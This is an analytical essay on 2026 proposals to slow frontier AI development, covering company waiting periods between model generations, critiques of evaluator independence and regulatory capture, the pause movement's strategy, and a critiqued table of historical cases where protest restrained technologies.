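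Under the November plan, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If each generation of models takes 180 days to build, a 75-day wait would cut the number of generations per year by about 30%. If AI shortened the building time to 30 days, the same wait would cut the number by about 70%. The rule would therefore slow companies most when AI was improving itself fastest. These figures assume that a company achieves nothing useful while it waits.

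Two groups of critics call such plans self-serving, for nearly opposite reasons. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company shapes the rules to suit itself, because start-ups cannot afford the fixed costs that large laboratories can. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks had said in September that product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline AI companies. A law that covered only the very largest developers would meet much of Sacks's objection, though the size threshold would need regular revision.

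In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the September plan would restrain Anthropic too little. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires them. Karpf expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they work beside will eventually apply for jobs there. The result, in Karpf's view, would resemble Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to check the energy company Enron.

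Karpf somewhat overstates the case for calling this self-regulation, since Amodei had asked governments to make other companies accept evaluators too. The November plan also asks for a legal mandate, but a mandate doesn't settle who pays the evaluators or who can dismiss them. Those details would largely determine whether the rule worked, and company lawyers are likely to know more about them than protesters do.

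### Do insiders strengthen the movement or replace its demand?

Protesters in San Francisco in March 2026 wanted the heads of AI companies to commit to a pause if everyone else did. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. If a law enforced this proposal, the result would be close to a conditional pause. The proposal goes further than Amodei's waiting period, which would end after a fixed time, and much further than the employees' letter.

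Such statements help campaigners get a hearing, because officials can no longer dismiss a slowdown as an idea held only by people who do not understand the technology. But insiders have also changed what many people are asking for. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws now call for coordinated efforts to "pace" development, using the companies' word rather than PauseAI's.

The companies' support is also less firm than it sounds. Brockman has backed both the proposed limits and a network that opposes candidates who do not share its pro-AI agenda. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws, only a voluntary accord the companies had signed at the White House. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that many in Washington have come to see company leaders as a political liability, so they may not be useful allies. The new Congress may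 be more receptive, because Democrats will control both houses from January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

A movement with recognised negotiators could publicly support a waiting period while pressing for a stricter condition at its end. A leaderless movement has to rely on its supporters to notice the difference between pacing and a pause. If it keeps demanding a full pause, it may not help moderates much. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, radical demands alone had almost no effect on support for the moderate group.

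### Past cases of restraint

The researcher who studied Europe's GM campaign for lessons about AI also studied six kinds of technology that governments or institutions had restrained, partly in reply to Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft's AI division, who argued in *The Coming Wave* that slowing down was not an available option. The study compared AI with technologies that had strong commercial or military backing and faced opposition from people who feared serious harm. It left out electricity and similar inventions because the forces behind them were so different.

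For each case, the researcher estimated how much protest had changed the probability of the outcome. If an experiment had a 30% chance of being cancelled without protest and a 70% chance with it, the effect would be 40 percentage points.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Changes to British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
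| Europe's halt to new GM approvals | 30–50 |
| Reagan's shift towards arms control | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar British experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out after 2011 | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Nuclear disarmament in Kazakhstan | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1–15 |

These figures are personal judgements based on two to four hours of research per case, and the researcher asked experts to point out mistakes, some of which are easy to find. The study dates the letter from SCoPEx's opponents to February 2022 but says Harvard's advisers then postponed the test until 2022, so at least one date must be wrong. It gives its highest estimate to British climate policy and credits Extinction Rebellion with bringing the net-zero law forward by one to three years, although ministers had asked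 for advice on the target before the group launched.

The original measure was also flawed because it subtracted the probability of success without protest from 100%, as though protest had made success certain. The researcher changed the definition after a reader pointed this out.

A deeper problem is that all the cases chosen ended in some kind of restraint. If protest added 25 points in six such cases but nothing in 54 others that the study left out, its average effect across all 60 would be only 2.5 points. Campaigners therefore cannot use the estimates to judge how likely they are to succeed.

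Earlier cases provide counterexamples to the claim that nobody can restrain a valuable technology. When another reader objected that AI companies could spend far more on lobbying than earlier industries, the researcher replied that Germany closed its reactors even though extending their lives had been worth about €73 billion to energy companies. But Germany had a Green party and had just seen the Fukushima accident. The link to protest is clearest for SCoPEx, a university project with little money at stake.

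### Should AI safety become a mass movement?

Campaigners disagree about whether to seek a large following. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues in Transformer that Congress will act on AI in any case, and that organised groups of voters will shape what it does. He warns that if people worried about catastrophe do not take part, the law will not address their concerns. John Sherman, who left the Center for AI Safety over his remark about burning down laboratories, wants campaigners to start with what already worries people, such as their children or a nearby data centre. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI risk, thinks the field has failed partly because people in it rarely talk to anyone outside it.

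Anton Leicht thinks a popular movement would endanger the two main assets of AI safety advocates, their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation. In his view, demands that draw a crowd, such as limits on data centres, do not necessarily make good policy, and the final law could fail to address the risk of catastrophe. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, has a similar worry and cites data centres' water use as one subject the two sides cannot agree on.

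November's local votes give some support to Leicht's fear, because they restricted buildings but did not regulate any model. But quiet work by experts has not produced lasting results either. Biden's executive order, for example, was revoked. McCoy is more convincing about how to get a law passed, and Leicht about what it might contain.

British abolitionists had both allies in Parliament and a large public campaign, which is why Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK finds their history encouraging. The abolitionists also agreed on a demand. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that his group welcomes people with any concern about AI if they support its proposed solutions. A leaderless movement has nobody who can set that condition for everyone in it.
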